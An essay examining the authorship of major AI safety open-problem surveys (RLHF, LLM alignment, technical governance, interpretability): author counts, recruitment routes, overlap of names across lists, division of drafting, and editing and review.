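# Who writes the large AI safety problem surveys, and what their author lists show

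## What are these surveys, and how many people write them?

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether from accidents, misuse or systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. An open-problem survey is a paper that collects unsolved research problems in a field and gives enough background on each for other people to start work on it. David Hilbert published a famous list of unsolved problems in mathematics in 1900, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites him as a precedent for its own list, which covers managing risks from the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

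*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is a good example of how such a paper works. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method companies use to adapt a language model to what people want from it. People rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Casper and colleagues go through these steps in order and list what goes wrong at each. They call a problem tractable if better methodology could deal with it inside RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They class careless mistakes by human evaluators as tractable, but the difficulty people have in judging hard tasks as fundamental.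 As evidence of that difficulty, they cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

Other surveys put more weight on research questions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 challenges and lists more than 200 numbered research questions under them, each roughly the size of a dissertation topic. One is whether researchers can build technical tools to check that a developer followed particular practices when making a model. The main text is about 100 pages long, and readers can take the challenges in any order.

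The intended readers vary. Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for junior researchers and newcomers to the area, and they assume about as much knowledge as a first-year graduate student in machine learning has. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) is meant for technical researchers and research funders. It covers the technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI, such as ways to verify where a computer chip is located. It includes a table that directs readers from seven technical backgrounds, including cryptography and hardware engineering, to the problems that suit them, and a two-page brief for policymakers. Ziosi and colleagues try to identify whether developers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers or outside evaluators are best placed to work on each problem. If these readers use the surveys as intended, the surveys will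 influence which topics graduate students choose and which projects funders pay for, so it is worth knowing who wrote them.

Most of these papers reach readers through arXiv, a free online repository of research papers whose moderators screen submissions but don't peer review them. Some also appear in Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal that makes its reviewers' comments public on the website OpenReview. Anwar and colleagues published there in September 2024, and Reuel and colleagues in 2025.

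### The people on the list

The names attached to these documents stand for very different amounts of work. Six terms help to keep them apart:

- A *lead author* starts the paper, recruits the other authors and edits the whole text.
- A *section author* is a co-author who writes or revises one part of the paper or a few parts.
- A co-author in an *advisory role* advised on the paper and did not draft a main part of it.
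- A *contributor* is a person whom a report names for input or attendance, and who may have written none of it.
- An *endorser* states agreement with a text without being its author, as someone does who signs an open letter.
- A *title-page affiliation* is the employer or institution beside an author's name, which may have changed since: Ben Bucknall appears under the University of Oxford on the survey he led with Anka Reuel, although he did the work while at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

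### Nine documents and their author counts

Small teams wrote the first surveys. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) has six authors and describes five practical problems of accidents in machine learning. It explains them through an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might, for example, knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), has four authors and covers four problem areas: making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering systems towards human values, and reducing wider risks in how people handle the systems, such as cyberattacks.

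One month before that successor came out, a group at Stanford University released a much larger report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). It introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Only part of the report surveys open problems. It covers what the models can do, where people might apply them, how they work and what they might do to society, and one of its 26 sections is about AI safety and alignment. It is an early case of more than a hundred people writing a single text about the risks of AI.

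The last two documents are *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The first covers research that tries to work out the computations inside a neural network. The second lists global research priorities for AI safety that came out of an international meeting, and unlike the other documents, it credits contributors instead of authors.

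| Document | Year | People named | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | 6 authors | Accidents in machine learning systems |
| Bommasani and colleagues | 2021 (August) | 114 authors | Opportunities and risks of foundation models |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2021 (September) | 4 authors | Safety problems in machine learning |
| Casper and colleagues | 2023 | 32 authors | Flaws and limits of RLHF |
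| Anwar and colleagues | 2024 | 42 authors | Alignment and safety of large language models |
| Reuel and colleagues | 2024 | 33 authors | Technical tools for AI governance |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 2025 | 29 authors | Understanding the insides of neural networks |
| Ziosi and colleagues | 2026 | at least 10 authors, with 16 organisations | Risk management for the most capable AI |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | 2026 | over 100 contributors | Global priorities for AI safety research |

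The 114 authors counted for the Stanford report include Dan Jurafsky and Isabelle Levent. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), a later paper on the social footprint of foundation models, lists both among the report's authors in its references. The Singapore figure is not comparable with the rest because it counts contributors, who may not have written any of the text.

Both very small and very large teams were writing these surveys in 2021. The four surveys in the table from 2023 to 2025 have between 29 and 42 authors each, so about thirty to forty had become an ordinary number for this kind of paper. We can't tell from the table what share of all AI safety surveys are this big, since it holds only nine documents and several of them are of interest because their author lists are long. Small teams also kept writing such papers. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by three people, Richard Ngo, Lawrence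 Chan and Sören Mindermann, among earlier works that compiled problems in AI safety.

The long author lists changed in length and in how many institutions they cover. The Stanford authors all appear under one university, while the 2024 survey of language model safety lists 42 authors under 23 numbered affiliations, most of them universities. A group on one campus can meet to argue over a draft, but a group spread across 23 institutions needs someone to bring it together, usually the lead author.

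Some of the growth depends on whom the lead authors count as an author. Anwar and colleagues mark 16 of their 42 names as advisory, and Casper and colleagues credit five of their 32 as advisors. Without the advisors, the two lists would have 26 and 27 names, still far more than the four or six of the earlier papers. Other people who helped are not listed as authors. Anwar and colleagues thank 29 people by name for discussions and feedback, and then "many others". In 2016 Amodei and colleagues thanked Greg Wayne in a footnote for suggesting one of their ideas for limiting a robot's side effects. Other lead authors might have listed some of these people as authors, or moved some advisors into the acknowledgements. A difference of five or ten names between two surveys is therefore weak evidence of how many people did the writing.

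### Why so many authors?

Three of the surveys explain their breadth, each differently. Bommasani and colleagues began in March 2021 as an informal community at Stanford. Besides AI researchers, it included people who wanted to apply the models in fields such as healthcare and law, and people concerned with ethics and economics. In discussion they found that they did not understand one another's subjects well, such as how the technology worked, how companies develop it, and how to think about the ethical questions. The existing literature covered only "bits and pieces", so they decided to write a fuller account together, which they describe as an experiment. They also argue that problems with technical, legal, ethical and political sides need several disciplines, and that universities have the widest range of disciplines in one place. This is a good reason to include a lawyer, an economist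 and a philosopher, but it does not by itself explain 114 authors, since a team of twenty could have covered the same disciplines in less detail.

Anwar and colleagues wrote their survey partly in response to safety agendas published by AI companies, which they thought lacked diversity and concentrated on the directions each company already favoured. They offered a "diverse academic authors lineup" and a wider range of research directions instead. They also wanted to rebut the belief, which spread after the success of large language models, that research with any impact now takes more resources than a university has. Having forty-odd authors, most of them academics, supports that rebuttal. Their argument for a diverse lineup assumes that a mixed group lists different problems from a company team, which may or may not be true.

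Sharkey and colleagues describe their review as a collection of its authors' perspectives, which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, synthesised on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. A funder that wants to know which problems a research community considers unsolved has to hear from much of that community. The review aims to capture the range of opinion within a single specialism, so its authors, unlike the Stanford survey's, need not come from different disciplines.

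Readers can only infer why the RLHF, governance and risk management surveys have so many authors, and the most likely reason is specialisation. The problems that Reuel and colleagues cover include stopping people from extracting a model's training data, making hardware resistant to tampering, and assessing the environmental impact of AI, and few researchers could write competently on all of them. The number of problems in each survey fits this explanation. Amodei and his five co-authors covered five problems, Hendrycks and his three co-authors covered four problem areas, and the 2024 survey of language model safety has 42 authors for 18 challenges. That is about one author per problem in the early papers and 2.3 in the later one, or about 1.4 without its 16 advisors. So the surveys probably gained authors partly because they took on more problems. The Stanford report doesn't fit as well,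 because it has 26 sections and more than four authors per section.

A second possible reason is that some of the knowledge was not in print. Casper and colleagues say that research and product teams already knew about many of the shortcomings of RLHF, but little public work had set them out systematically. A lead author who brings in people with first-hand experience of a problem can include this unpublished knowledge.

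A third possible reason for adding co-authors is to reach more readers. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known researchers in the field, is an author of both the 2024 survey of language model safety and the survey of technical AI governance, and his name probably attracts readers who would otherwise skip a hundred-page agenda. Every co-author is also likely to recommend the paper to students and colleagues. The lead authors do not give this as a motive, and the author lists alone cannot establish it, but adding a name takes little work compared with the weeks needed to write and edit another section.

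## How do lead authors find and choose their co-authors?

In the surveys and similar reports, lead authors find co-authors in five ways. They ask colleagues and friends, invite experts on particular topics, work on a commission from a funder, recruit workshop participants, or put out an open call. Most probably combine several of these. Official documents work differently. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) names contributors from a conference.

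Title pages and acknowledgements name the people who joined or helped but not those who said no, and this gap in the evidence affects everything below.

### Colleagues and friends

Lead authors can most easily ask people who work nearby, and Casper and colleagues probably found many of their co-authors this way. Stephen Casper was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), his fellow lead Xander Davies was at Harvard University, and nine of their thirty co-authors came from those two universities. Another four were at the University of California, Berkeley, four at Cambridge and three at ETH Zurich, so these five universities account for 22 of the 32 names. Clusters like these would appear if Casper and Davies asked people they knew and those people suggested colleagues.

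A shared employer is weak evidence of friendship, though. MIT's computer science laboratory is large, and a lead who searched the literature for experts on human feedback would also have found many at these universities. We can't tell from the title page whether the lead already knew the co-authors or found them through their papers.

This difficulty is greater in the governance survey. One lead author, Anka Reuel, was at Stanford, and the other, Ben Bucknall, had ties to both Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Of their 31 co-authors, 15 list at least one of those three institutions. But the Centre employs people because they study AI governance, so a lead who wanted the best experts would have recruited there even without a connection to it.

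By the same measure, the other two surveys drew less on their leads' institutions. Five of Usman Anwar's 41 co-authors on the survey of language model safety were at Cambridge with him. The interpretability review had 27 authors besides its two corresponding authors, and four of the 27 were at Apollo Research.

David Krueger of Cambridge, a close colleague of Anwar's, is listed last of 42 authors on the language model safety survey, on a line of his own. In machine learning, the last place usually goes to the senior researcher who supervised the project. Krueger also co-wrote the RLHF survey, as did Anwar and two others from Cambridge, Lauro Langosco and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. Langosco then became a co-author of the language model safety survey, which Anwar led, and Krasheninnikov commented on its draft.

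### Experts invited for a topic

The survey by Anwar and colleagues is the best example of a lead author going well beyond his own institution. Anwar seems to have started with an outline and discussed it with people outside the project. In the acknowledgements, he personally thanks ten people, including Nicholas Carlini, Sam Bowman and Geoffrey Irving, for "discussions and feedback on the idea and initial outline(s)". Another 19 people, and others who aren't named, commented on the draft. Carlini was a good person to ask because he had co-written the 2021 survey of safety problems in machine learning.

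None of the ten people who helped shape the plan became an author. Anwar may not have asked them, or they may not have had time, but it isn't clear from the acknowledgements which.

The 41 co-authors came from several fields. BuzzRobot's *What makes LLM alignment and safety challenging*, a notice for an online talk by Anwar, describes a project he led with more than 35 co-authors from natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language), machine learning, AI safety and AI ethics. The list also includes an economist, Anton Korinek, and a law professor, Lilian Edwards. One would invite them if the plan already had sections on economic effects and governance.

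The citations fit this too. The part on global economic development cites earlier work by Korinek, and the part on governance cites work by several other co-authors, including Alan Chan, Markus Anderljung, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Perhaps Anwar invited people whose papers the survey would have to discuss anyway. But the citations are weak evidence of this, because authors tend to cite themselves and may have added them after joining.

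Some invitations may have brought in two or three people at once. Two of the 14 major contributors, Javier Rando and Daniel Paleka, were at ETH Zurich, as was one advisor, Florian Tramèr. New York University also had two major contributors and one advisor. A junior researcher who agreed to write a section might well ask a senior colleague to advise on it, or a senior researcher with no time to write might recommend someone junior. In either case, the lead author would choose only some of the names directly.

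*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives much firmer evidence of recruitment by topic. The report covers the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, such as collusion. It has 44 authors, and an appendix states what each one did. All twelve people listed as major contributors led or co-led a section. Even the advisors had particular topics. Georgios Piliouras, for example, advised only on the section about destabilising dynamics, which covers feedback loops and chaotic behaviour in groups of AI systems. The appendix doesn't show how Lewis Hammond, the lead author, approached these people, but recruitment probably started from a list of topics, since nearly all of them are tied to one.

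A lead author could also pick experts by a fixed rule. *Expert Survey* (2025) used one to recruit participants for a questionnaire about research priorities, though they did not become co-authors. Its organisers divided research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 sub-areas and chose key publications for each. They invited the publications' first authors and some of the other authors, then added names from further literature searches and talks with specialists. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 assessed at least one sub-area, giving 546 assessments, or about five for each sub-area.

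About one expert in ten took part, and answering a questionnaire is less work than writing a section. Authorship is a better reward, which might make people more willing. But at the same rate, a lead author would have to write to about 400 people to get 41 co-authors. This is a strong practical reason to start with people who already know the lead and are likely to answer.

A fixed rule lets readers see how many people declined or never replied, and judge whether the 53 are typical of the 515. They can't do either with an ordinary author list. If researchers who thought a survey's topic was misguided all declined to join, the finished list would look the same as if every expert had been enthusiastic.

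### A commission from a funder

Apollo Research put together the interpretability review by Sharkey and colleagues "on behalf of Schmidt Sciences", a funder that backed the review and may have initiated it. The review has 29 authors from 18 organisations, or 19 if one counts separately the two London colleges where Nandi Schoots worked. Six were at Apollo Research. The others were at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities such as Melbourne and Tel Aviv, and small research organisations such as Timaeus and Decode Research.

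A commission can help a lead author recruit co-authors. Lee Sharkey and his colleague Bilal Chughtai could approach researchers at rival organisations with a request that came, in part, from a philanthropic funder. A researcher who would hesitate to help a competitor with its own agenda might agree to help a funder find out which problems are unsolved. Researchers may also want to influence the review because the funder may go on to pay for work on the problems it identifies. These motives are guesses, since Sharkey and colleagues don't describe them on the title page, but they would help explain why people from 18 organisations worked on one paper.

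Influence is also the main worry about this route. Researchers who help write a funder's list of open problems may later apply to that funder for money to solve them. They know the problems best, so it would be hard to write the list without them, but each has a reason to describe their own line of work as important and unfinished. Including researchers from a wide range of organisations limits this bias because their interests differ, but it doesn't help with an interest they all share, such as more money for interpretability research in general.

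The funder may also have chosen some of the names. The phrase "on behalf of" would fit either Schmidt Sciences giving Apollo Research a list of people to consult or Apollo Research choosing everyone itself.

### Attendance at a workshop

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) has the most detailed account of recruitment through a workshop. It is a report on ways to check AI developers' claims, such as a claim that they protect users' data, rather than an open-problem survey, but a large group wrote it in much the same way. The project began in earnest with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The organisers chose whom to invite based on a paper they had written beforehand, which identified several dimensions of trust in AI. Thirty-five people attended, from universities, companies and civil society groups.

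After the workshop, some attendees chose to help write the report. The leads then invited new authors with expertise the workshop had lacked, which filled some of the gaps. Experts drafted the subsections they knew about.

The co-authors still did not cover every dimension of trust, so the leads gradually narrowed the report from trust in AI development to claims that outsiders can verify. They wanted to "stay in our lane". This is direct evidence that recruitment can decide what a paper covers.

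The leads also reported that fewer than a third of the workshop's participants were women, that people of colour were under-represented, and that the organisers would have liked a wider range of countries, incomes, political views and religions. They published this partly to help others planning similar projects. The information is useful because the guest list's biases affect both the workshop and the choice of co-authors, which starts from that list.

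The report on multi-agent risks is a weaker example of this route than it first appears. Researchers at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work on cooperation between AI systems, organised the report after talks in 2023 with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. That year the foundation and Apart Research, another nonprofit, held a hackathon that produced some of the report's case studies. Two authors, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi and Alexander Meinke, each have one case study as their only listed contribution, and they may have joined through the hackathon. But Hammond and colleagues thank the hackathon's participants as a group, and don't say which case studies came from the event or that anyone became an author by attending.

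Other papers thank meeting attendees in the acknowledgements. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, thanks 28 participants by name for their contributions. A lead author can therefore involve many experts without making all of them authors.

### Open calls

Of the five routes, only an open call lets a stranger come forward without an invitation. For example, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a related kind of paper, collects anecdotes about AI systems, some amusing and some worrying, for discussions of AI safety. Its leads put out an open call for stories through their own networks and on public social media.

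They decided beforehand not to make people who sent in a story co-authors. They had made submitters co-authors on an earlier collection, which covered only AI methods that imitate evolution, and they report "many challenges throughout the process". For the new paper, they promised instead to name contributors in the text and cite their work. They don't say what the challenges were. Some may have arisen because every co-author has to approve the final text and may want a say in parts they know little about.

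An open call would probably work less well for an open-problem survey than it does for a collection of anecdotes. An editor can check an anecdote in an hour or so, and can drop a bad one without much harm to the rest. A survey section on, say, the limits of human oversight takes months of work by someone who knows the literature, and the lead author can't easily tell from a stranger's reply to a social media post whether they can write it. Even a public call reaches mostly people who already follow the organisers or know someone who does.

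### How many names do the lists share?

If lead authors mostly ask people they know, the same names should turn up on several surveys. This can be tested on the four surveys from 2023 to 2025, which cover RLHF (32 authors), language model safety (42), governance (33) and interpretability (29). The lists have 136 places in total, filled by 121 people, of whom 108 appear on one list and 13 on more than one. Stephen Casper is on all four, and the other twelve are on two each.

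The number of shared names means little unless it is compared with something, such as the number expected by chance. If two lead authors each drew names at random from the same pool, the expected overlap would be the product of the lengths of their lists divided by the size of the pool. The 515 researchers *Expert Survey* invited are a rough stand-in for that pool. For the RLHF and language model safety lists, the expected overlap is 32 × 42 ÷ 515, or about 2.6 names.

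| Pair of surveys | Names shared | Expected by chance (pool of 515) | Shared names other than Casper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and language model safety | 7 | 2.6 | Anwar, Hase, Korbak, Krueger, Langosco, Rando |
| Language model safety and governance | 5 | 2.7 | Anderljung, Bengio, Chan, Hammond |
| RLHF and interpretability | 2 | 1.8 | Michaud |
| Governance and interpretability | 2 | 1.9 | Bau |
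| RLHF and governance | 1 | 2.1 | none |
| Language model safety and interpretability | 1 | 2.4 | none |

Four of the six pairs share about as many names as expected by chance, or fewer. The first two pairs share more, and the RLHF and language model safety lists share nearly three times the expected number.

This comparison is crude because it assumes that every researcher is equally likely to be invited, when well-known people get far more invitations. The size of the pool is also a guess. With a pool of 1,000, the expected numbers would fall by about half, and every pair would share at least about as many names as chance predicts, with most sharing clearly more. The size of the pool doesn't affect the ranking of the pairs, and the first pair is well ahead in any case.

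Anwar co-authored the RLHF survey in 2023 and led the language model safety survey in 2024. Six of his 41 co-authors in 2024 had worked on the earlier paper with him. Two of them, Krueger and Langosco, were at Cambridge, and the other four were elsewhere. Three of the six, Casper, Rando and Peter Hase, became major contributors to the second survey. The subjects are close, since the second survey has a section on the weaknesses of methods like RLHF. Anwar probably went back to these six because he had just seen their work on a related paper.

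Hammond seems to have done something similar a year later. He co-wrote both the language model safety survey and the governance survey before he led the report on multi-agent risks. Five of his 43 co-authors on that report had worked on the language model safety survey with him: Chan, Kasirzadeh, Jakob Foerster, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Sumeet Motwani. One of the challenges in that survey was the safety of many interacting AI systems, which Hammond's report then covered at length. Reuel, who had led the governance survey, had a smaller role on Hammond's report. Hammond and colleagues also thank Anwar for discussions.

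People who work on one of these surveys learn how to put one together and meet several dozen possible co-authors for the next one. This probably helps explain why the format spread so quickly after 2023.

Casper is on all four lists and is also the third author of the 2026 survey by Ziosi and colleagues. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists him as a writer too, along with Bucknall, Kasirzadeh and Jessica Newman, who were each on one of the four lists. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues as a recent example of the same problem-listing approach. The author lists don't show whether lead authors seek him out because he has done this work so often or whether he offers his help.

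### Do the same people write all of these surveys?

Nearly nine in ten of the 121 people on the four author lists appear on only one. The interpretability review shares three of its 29 authors with the other three surveys. Adding the report on multi-agent risks makes little difference. Seven of its 44 authors were already on one of the four lists, Casper is not on its list, and the share of people who appear only once stays at about 89 per cent. That share would be far lower if a small group were writing all the surveys.

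The choice of papers affects these numbers. Four surveys on different subjects will share fewer authors than four on the same subject, because few people are experts on both tamper-proof chips and the insides of neural networks. The two surveys closest in subject share the most authors. Surveys that all dealt with language models might look much more like the work of one group.

Counting authors also misses weaker ties. Five of the people whom Anwar and colleagues thank for comments on their draft each co-wrote one of the other three surveys: Bucknall, Chughtai, Krasheninnikov, Sara Hooker and Neel Nanda. Of the 35 people at the 2019 workshop in San Francisco, Andrew Trask and Ben Garfinkel later co-wrote the governance survey, Ó hÉigeartaigh the language model safety survey, and Gillian Hadfield the multi-agent report. Krueger, Hooker and Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the interpretability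 review, all took part in the meeting on openness and safety. People who never share an author list may still have read each other's drafts and attended the same meetings, so their views may be less independent than the lists suggest.

The author lists don't show whether the circle of authors is closed to outsiders. Most of the names on each list are new to the set, but a newcomer may be a student or colleague of someone already in the circle rather than a stranger who wrote an impressive paper. Settling this would require knowing how each person came to join, whom the lead authors asked first, and whether anyone offered to help and was turned away. Lead authors could publish most of this in a paragraph, as the organisers of the 2019 workshop did for their own guest list.

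## How is the writing divided, and who has the last word?

Once lead authors have their co-authors, they have to choose the paper's sections, get people to write them, fit the drafts together and deal with disagreements. They explain fairly well how they chose a taxonomy, the set of categories a survey uses to sort its problems. They say much less about who drafted what, and almost nothing about how they settled disputes.

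### Who decides on the categories?

The taxonomy matters early because it determines which sections the paper has, and so which experts it needs. Reuel and colleagues describe how they developed theirs in an appendix to the governance survey. They searched the literature and then consulted a focus group of five experts. Their scheme already classified work by capacity, meaning something that governance requires people to be able to do, such as getting access to a model or verifying a claim about it. On the group's advice, they added a second dimension, the target, which is the part of AI development where the capacity is applied, such as the training data, the chips or the finished model. The leads then revised the scheme in rounds with more than 30 authors and some outside experts, and discussed a draft at a meeting of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

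Adding targets as a dimension changes who can write the paper. Without targets, one section on verification would have to explain both how to check which data a developer trained a model on, which is a machine learning problem, and how to check where a chip is, which is mostly a hardware engineering problem. With targets, a different specialist can write about each. So the advice of five people probably affected how all 33 authors divided the writing.

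People can change the categories if they comment early, but those who join once the sections exist can mostly change only what goes inside them. The rounds with more than 30 authors gave latecomers some chance to object, but Reuel and colleagues don't report what changed in those rounds or whether anyone wanted a different scheme altogether.

The RLHF survey was easier to organise at first, because Casper and colleagues could arrange their main list of problems around the three steps of RLHF, which leaves little to argue about. Whether each problem is tractable or fundamental is far more open to dispute. The authors admit in a footnote that the distinction is "soft" and that some cases are marginal. Their example is the simple mistakes that human evaluators make when short of time or attention. They call this problem tractable because developers can clearly do something about it, even though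 nobody can eliminate the mistakes entirely.

They also give their reasons for every label in an appendix. This is good practice, because a reader who thinks a label is wrong can answer the argument for it. But the authors don't say who chose the labels or what happened when two of them disagreed.

Anwar and colleagues sorted their 18 challenges into three groups. Seven concern the scientific understanding of language models, six the methods for developing and deploying them, and five their effects on society and how to govern them. They gave priority to challenges that are ready for research, relevant to the harms of current and forthcoming models, and "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)". Someone had to judge which challenges met these criteria, and people in AI safety disagree about what counts as speculative, since some worry most about systems that nobody has built yet. If the others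 rejected a co-author's challenge as too speculative, readers of the finished paper could not tell. Anwar had taken his first outlines to people outside the project, so he and a small circle probably settled the main headings before most of the section authors began to write.

### Who drafts each part?

The RLHF survey's three-sentence contribution statement lists Casper and Davies as the "central writers and organizers", 25 people as having "contributed to writing and planning the paper", and five as advisors. It doesn't show how much each of the 25 wrote, and a few may have helped only with the writing or only with the planning.

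The phrase "central writers" does suggest that the leads wrote or rewrote much of the text themselves, and the amount of reading makes this plausible. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* reviews over 250 papers, according to the 2023 LessWrong post that announced it. That is about nine papers for each of the 27 people who wrote or planned. Casper and Davies would have had to read about 125 each to cover them all, which is a lot but not impossible for two researchers who already knew the area. So the amount of reading doesn't prove that the survey needed 27 people. The others may have contributed more through their knowledge of particular problems than through the hours they worked.

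The division of work is more visible in the 2021 Stanford report on foundation models, where each of the 26 sections has its own named authors. A reader with a question about the section on law knows whom to ask. The authors could hardly have finished such a long report in the five months between their first meetings and its release without working on many sections at once, which is easier when each section has its own team.

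The surveys of RLHF, language model safety and technical governance don't put names on their sections, and their authors give no reason. Perhaps the leads edited so heavily that no section was still one person's work, or perhaps they wanted readers to treat the paper as a single work. Hammond and colleagues used something like the Stanford arrangement in their 2025 report on multi-agent risks, which has an appendix naming the people who led each section.

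### How much did each author of the language model survey write?

Anwar and colleagues don't say who wrote which challenge, but the roles marked on their title page allow a rough estimate of how the writing was divided. Besides Anwar, the page lists 14 major contributors, 16 advisors and 11 people with no marked role. The table divides the 18 challenges, 200 questions and 100 pages among them under three assumptions about who did the drafting.

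| Who drafted the text | People | Challenges each | Questions each | Pages each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and the major contributors | 15 | 1.2 | 13 | 6.7 |
| The same people and the 11 unmarked authors | 26 | 0.7 | 8 | 3.8 |
| All 42 authors | 42 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.4 |

The first row is probably closest to the truth for most of the text, with the unmarked authors adding some passages. If so, each main drafter wrote little more than one challenge, or about 13 questions and seven pages, roughly the length of a short conference paper. A doctoral student already working on the topic could write that alongside other projects, which helps explain how one lead author could persuade so many people to do it.

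The survey had fewer than one major contributor for each challenge, so very few people may have written any one page. It lists 42 authors, but perhaps one, two or three people drafted the pages on data poisoning, with an advisor reading them afterwards. The total number of authors is therefore a poor measure of how many people worked out any particular claim, though a specialist's draft may be better than a committee's.

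The averages also hide differences between people. Anwar had to write or commission the introduction, the definitions, the overview of each group of challenges and the summary tables, and he may have drafted several challenges. Some major contributors may have written two challenges and others half of one. Only a statement from the authors could show who wrote what.

### Why are the sections self-contained?

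Anwar and colleagues made every challenge self-contained, and Reuel and colleagues did the same with their sections. Anwar and colleagues explain that few people will read 100 pages from start to finish. A student looking for a dissertation topic wants to go straight to the challenge on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) without first reading about scaling laws.

Self-contained sections also suit the authors. If no section depends on another, fifteen people can write at the same time. A lead author can cut or replace an overdue section without damaging the rest, and an advisor can check just the topic they know. Anwar and colleagues made this easier by giving every challenge the same structure, with motivation, background and related work followed by directions for future research.

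Dividing the writing leads to repetition. In the language model survey, the challenge on how scale affects capabilities is followed by one on reasoning, which opens with the question of whether scale improves reasoning. The limits of benchmarks come up in the challenge on estimating capabilities and again, in another form, in the challenge on evaluations. Difficulties with human oversight appear under both agents and evaluations. Much of this is unavoidable if each challenge has to make sense on its own, but an author who starts from one of these sections may not notice that another section makes the same point with different citations.

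Another drawback is uneven depth. The challenge on interpretability has 11 subsections, while the challenge on trade-offs between safety and performance has four. The challenge on how scale affects capabilities takes up about seven pages, and the one on reasoning takes up about four. These differences might simply reflect how much research there is on each subject, or they might reflect which section authors had more time or more to say. Readers can't tell from the paper which explanation applies, so the number of pages on a problem isn't a reliable measure of its importance.

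I think the most serious risk of dividing the writing is that the survey will miss connections between problems, since gaps like these are hard to notice. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had six authors and five problems, which form ten pairs, so the group could discuss every pair in an afternoon. "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" (2024) has eighteen challenges, which form 153 pairs. Most of these pairs don't matter much, but some do. For example, a model that can send emails and run programs is more dangerous if outsiders can hijack it through text hidden on a web page, so a researcher would want to read the challenges on agents and prompt injection together. With about one main drafter per challenge, the two sections usually have different drafters, and neither has been asked to write about the connection. The lead author is often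 the only person who knows every section well enough to spot it.

Lead authors can cover a connection between two topics by giving it its own section. Casper and colleagues did this for the problems that arise from training the reward model and the language model together. They describe these problems as rather unique to RLHF, while many of the others in the survey are cases of broader difficulties in machine learning. Authors who had each covered only one of the two training steps could easily have left out this distinctive material.

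### Who merges the drafts and settles disagreements?

The lead authors almost certainly merge the drafts, although they seldom say so. Casper and Davies come closest, describing themselves as "central writers and organizers". Reuel and Bucknall do not state who edited the governance survey, but a note on its first page says that being an author doesn't mean endorsing everything in it, except for the two of them. Nobody else has to stand behind the whole text, so presumably nobody else had the final say over it.

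None of the three surveys has a published rule for settling disputes, such as a vote or the kind of steering committee some official reports have. In practice, a lead author can change the wording, cut the passage, or include both views. A co-author who still objects can accept the result or take their name off the paper. Knowing about withdrawals would help readers judge how serious the disagreements were, but the title page doesn't show them.

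An open-problem survey can avoid a dispute by printing the disagreement as an open problem. Anwar and colleagues do this with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. One subsection asks whether this is only sophisticated pattern-matching, and the next asks whether it comes from the model running a learning process of its own, which researchers call mesa-optimisation. People who favour opposite answers can both sign the paper. People writing a report that recommends a policy have to decide whether they recommend it. The open-problem format is therefore easier for a large group to finish, but a finished survey is weak evidence that its authors agreed about much.

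A paper needs its words to mean the same thing throughout, and posing questions doesn't ensure that. Anwar and colleagues therefore defined their terms near the start. They call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human intends, and they specify that this human is the model's developer, not its user. This choice matters because a model could follow its developer's intentions perfectly and still harm the people who use it. They acknowledge that alignment in this sense could even make a system more dangerous if the developer wanted that. Much later in the survey, a subsection asks whether value alignment is the right framework at all. The definition lets the section authors write consistently without having to agree that it is the best one.

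Having many authors doesn't guarantee careful editing either. In the arXiv version of the RLHF survey, Casper and colleagues write of the fundamental problems that "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". In the next sentence they recommend avoiding these problems or compensating for them with other safety measures, and in the closing discussion they write that RLHF can't fully solve them, so the word "not" has evidently dropped out. The slip is small, but it is in a sentence that explains the survey's main distinction. It got past 32 authors and the seven people they thank for feedback, some of whom may have assumed that somebody else was checking that page.

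### What does peer review change?

All three surveys went through TMLR's usual peer review. Casper and colleagues published first, in December 2023. Three reviewers assess each submission and discuss it with the authors. According to TMLR's guide for editors, the reviewers recommend a decision two to four weeks after the third review arrives, and the editor in charge then decides. Other OpenReview users can comment under their own names during the review, and people can volunteer to review a submission. TMLR accepts surveys but asks their authors to emphasise what they contribute.

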